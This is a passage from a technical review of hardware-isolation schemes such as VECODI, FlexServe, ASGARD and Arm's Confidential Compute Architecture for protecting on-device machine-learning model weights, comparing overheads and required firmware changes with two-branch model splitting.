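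TZ-LLM had rejected page-by-page protection because it slowed ordinary apps by 2.0% on average, and by up to 9.8%, while it was active. FlexServe limits this slowdown by turning the protection off when no protected model is in use. However, its monitor runs partly at the processor's highest privilege level, so the manufacturer would have to accept changes to the device's most sensitive firmware.

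### A third environment on microcontrollers

Microcontrollers don't have gigabytes of spare memory or the hardware to run a hypervisor. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) instead uses ordinary memory and protects it only when necessary. It relies on a feature of TrustZone-M, the microcontroller version of TrustZone, that lets the secure world change which addresses are secure while the device is running.

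Their isolation method, SHANGRI-LA, works as follows:

1. The secure world marks an area of ordinary memory as secure, checks that the inference code is genuine and decrypts the private weights into the area.
2. When an authorised user requests an inference, the secure world turns off interrupts, marks the area as non-secure and starts the inference code.
3. When the code finishes, the secure world erases its temporary data and marks the area as secure again.

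The weights are readable during the second step, but the processor has only one core and no interrupt can stop the inference code, so no other program can run. The inference code has no access to the secure world, so a bug in it can't expose the device's keys.

In VECODI, the complete system, the secure world can also sign a proof that a particular result came from the genuine code and model, which would let a hospital, for example, check a reading from a remote heart monitor. It counts inferences and refuses requests beyond a limit set by the model's provider, which directly addresses black-box stealing.

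Kiri and colleagues tested VECODI on a NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q, a development board with a 110 MHz Cortex-M33 processor. Their small ResNet occupied 76.4 KB, too much for the board's 64 KB of secure memory. Protection added 0.83 milliseconds to an inference of 1.16 seconds, or 0.07%, and signing a proof took another 230 milliseconds. The secure world needed 1,523 lines of code, and would have needed 34,865 if it had also held the inference software.

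However, the test encrypted only the last three layers, about half of the weights, and left the rest readable. Splits of this kind protected models poorly in Zhang and colleagues' stealing tests on larger networks. VECODI can also encrypt the whole model, and the entire decrypted network fit in the board's 192 KB of ordinary memory. Preparation took 19 milliseconds for 5 KB of private weights and 77 milliseconds for 39.5 KB. At that rate, preparing the complete model would take about 140 milliseconds, usually once per session, so there seems to be little reason to leave any of it exposed.

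A more serious drawback is that the device ignores all interrupts for more than a second per inference. That may be fine for a camera that occasionally classifies a picture, but not for a controller that has to react quickly.

### Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture

Arm's longer-term solution is the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), an optional part of its Armv9 processor designs. Linaro, which develops software for Arm chips, describes TrustZone's secure world as a single fixed domain, typically owned by the platform vendor. CCA adds protected virtual machines called realms, which app developers could use without sharing that domain.

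*Sharing is caring* (2026) explains that the hardware keeps a table of which world owns each small block of memory and checks it whenever a program accesses memory. Realms can therefore use any free memory, with no fixed limit. They are also safe from the secure world, which can read everything in ASGARD's virtual machines. CCA also encrypts realm memory to protect it from someone who probes the memory chips.

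*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) ran language-model agents in several realms with less than 5.15% overhead compared with ordinary processes. This result is only an approximation because the experiments had to emulate CCA using *OpenCCA* (2025), a research platform that runs CCA software on a $250 board without the new hardware.

When Arm introduced CCA in 2021, it expected chips in two to three years, according to WikiChip Fuse's *Arm Introduces Its Confidential Compute Architecture*. In April 2026, Abdollahi and colleagues wrote that no hardware with native CCA was commercially available. Servers seem likely to get CCA first. In January 2026, ianm-nv, a contributor to NVIDIA's version of Linux, proposed changes to support it on the company's Vera platforms. As of late 2026, no phone or small board appears to offer CCA to developers.

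CCA alone would also protect only computation on the CPU. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) notes that extending CCA's realms to accelerators on the device is still at the research prototype stage. Moon and colleagues suggest adding ASGARD's passthrough to the firmware that manages realms.

### What whole-model protection requires

If the whole model runs in the TEE, the developer can ship the original instead of a two-branch substitute. This requires no retraining, usually loses no accuracy, and means the developer doesn't have to attack each finished model to find out what its exposed branch reveals. It also protects the model's general abilities, which a public backbone cannot do.

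The cost is that someone has to change the device's basic software:

| Approach | Changes needed to the device's software | Model weights the attacker can read |
|---|---|---|
| ASGARD | Hypervisor | None |
| TZ-LLM | Trusted OS, and two Linux drivers | None |
| FlexServe | Hypervisor, secure monitor and trusted OS | None |
| VECODI | Secure-world firmware | None, if the developer encrypts the whole model |
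| Two-branch substitute | None, apart from installing a trusted application | The exposed branch |

These changes can be small. TZ-LLM added only 112 lines to the trusted OS and 364 to Linux. But an app developer can't make such changes, and they don't transfer automatically to other chips. ASGARD needs an NPU with its own IOMMU and a reliable reset. Moon and colleagues found that on Google's Pixel 6, the hypervisor would have to call the secure world to reset the accelerator, which would add code and delay.

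More trusted code also means more places for bugs. TZ-LLM puts a complete language-model program in the secure world, though the trusted OS prevents that program from accessing other applications' memory. In ASGARD, the weakness is that Linux still delivers the NPU's interrupts, so an attacker could send a false one and make the next operation start on incomplete data. In the worst case, the output might reveal weights directly, although Moon and colleagues think extracting a whole model this way would be difficult.

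### Where a two-branch substitute still has a case

A company that makes its own cameras or phones usually controls the firmware. If its chip is suitable, whole-model protection is the better choice because the measured overheads are low. The same applies to microcontrollers that can run VECODI, provided the application can tolerate its pauses. On any device, a model that fits in secure memory and runs fast enough on the CPU doesn't need a split.

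Most independent app developers can't use a two-branch substitute, because the secure branch has to run as a trusted application. TrustZone's secure world is for applications that the firmware's manufacturer deploys (Kuhne, Sridhara and colleagues, 2026), so a developer needs the manufacturer's cooperation to install even a small secure branch.

The remaining case is a developer who can install a trusted application but can't change the firmware, on a device with a fast GPU and little secure memory. The Jetson Orin on which Kang and colleagues tested SPOILER has this kind of hardware. Older phones might also qualify if the manufacturer cooperates. On such devices, pairing a small secure branch with a large exposed one may be the only way to use the GPU's speed and still get some protection, provided the exposed branch is of little use to a thief. This group of devices should shrink as new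 chips arrive, but devices already in use will not gain CCA through a software update.
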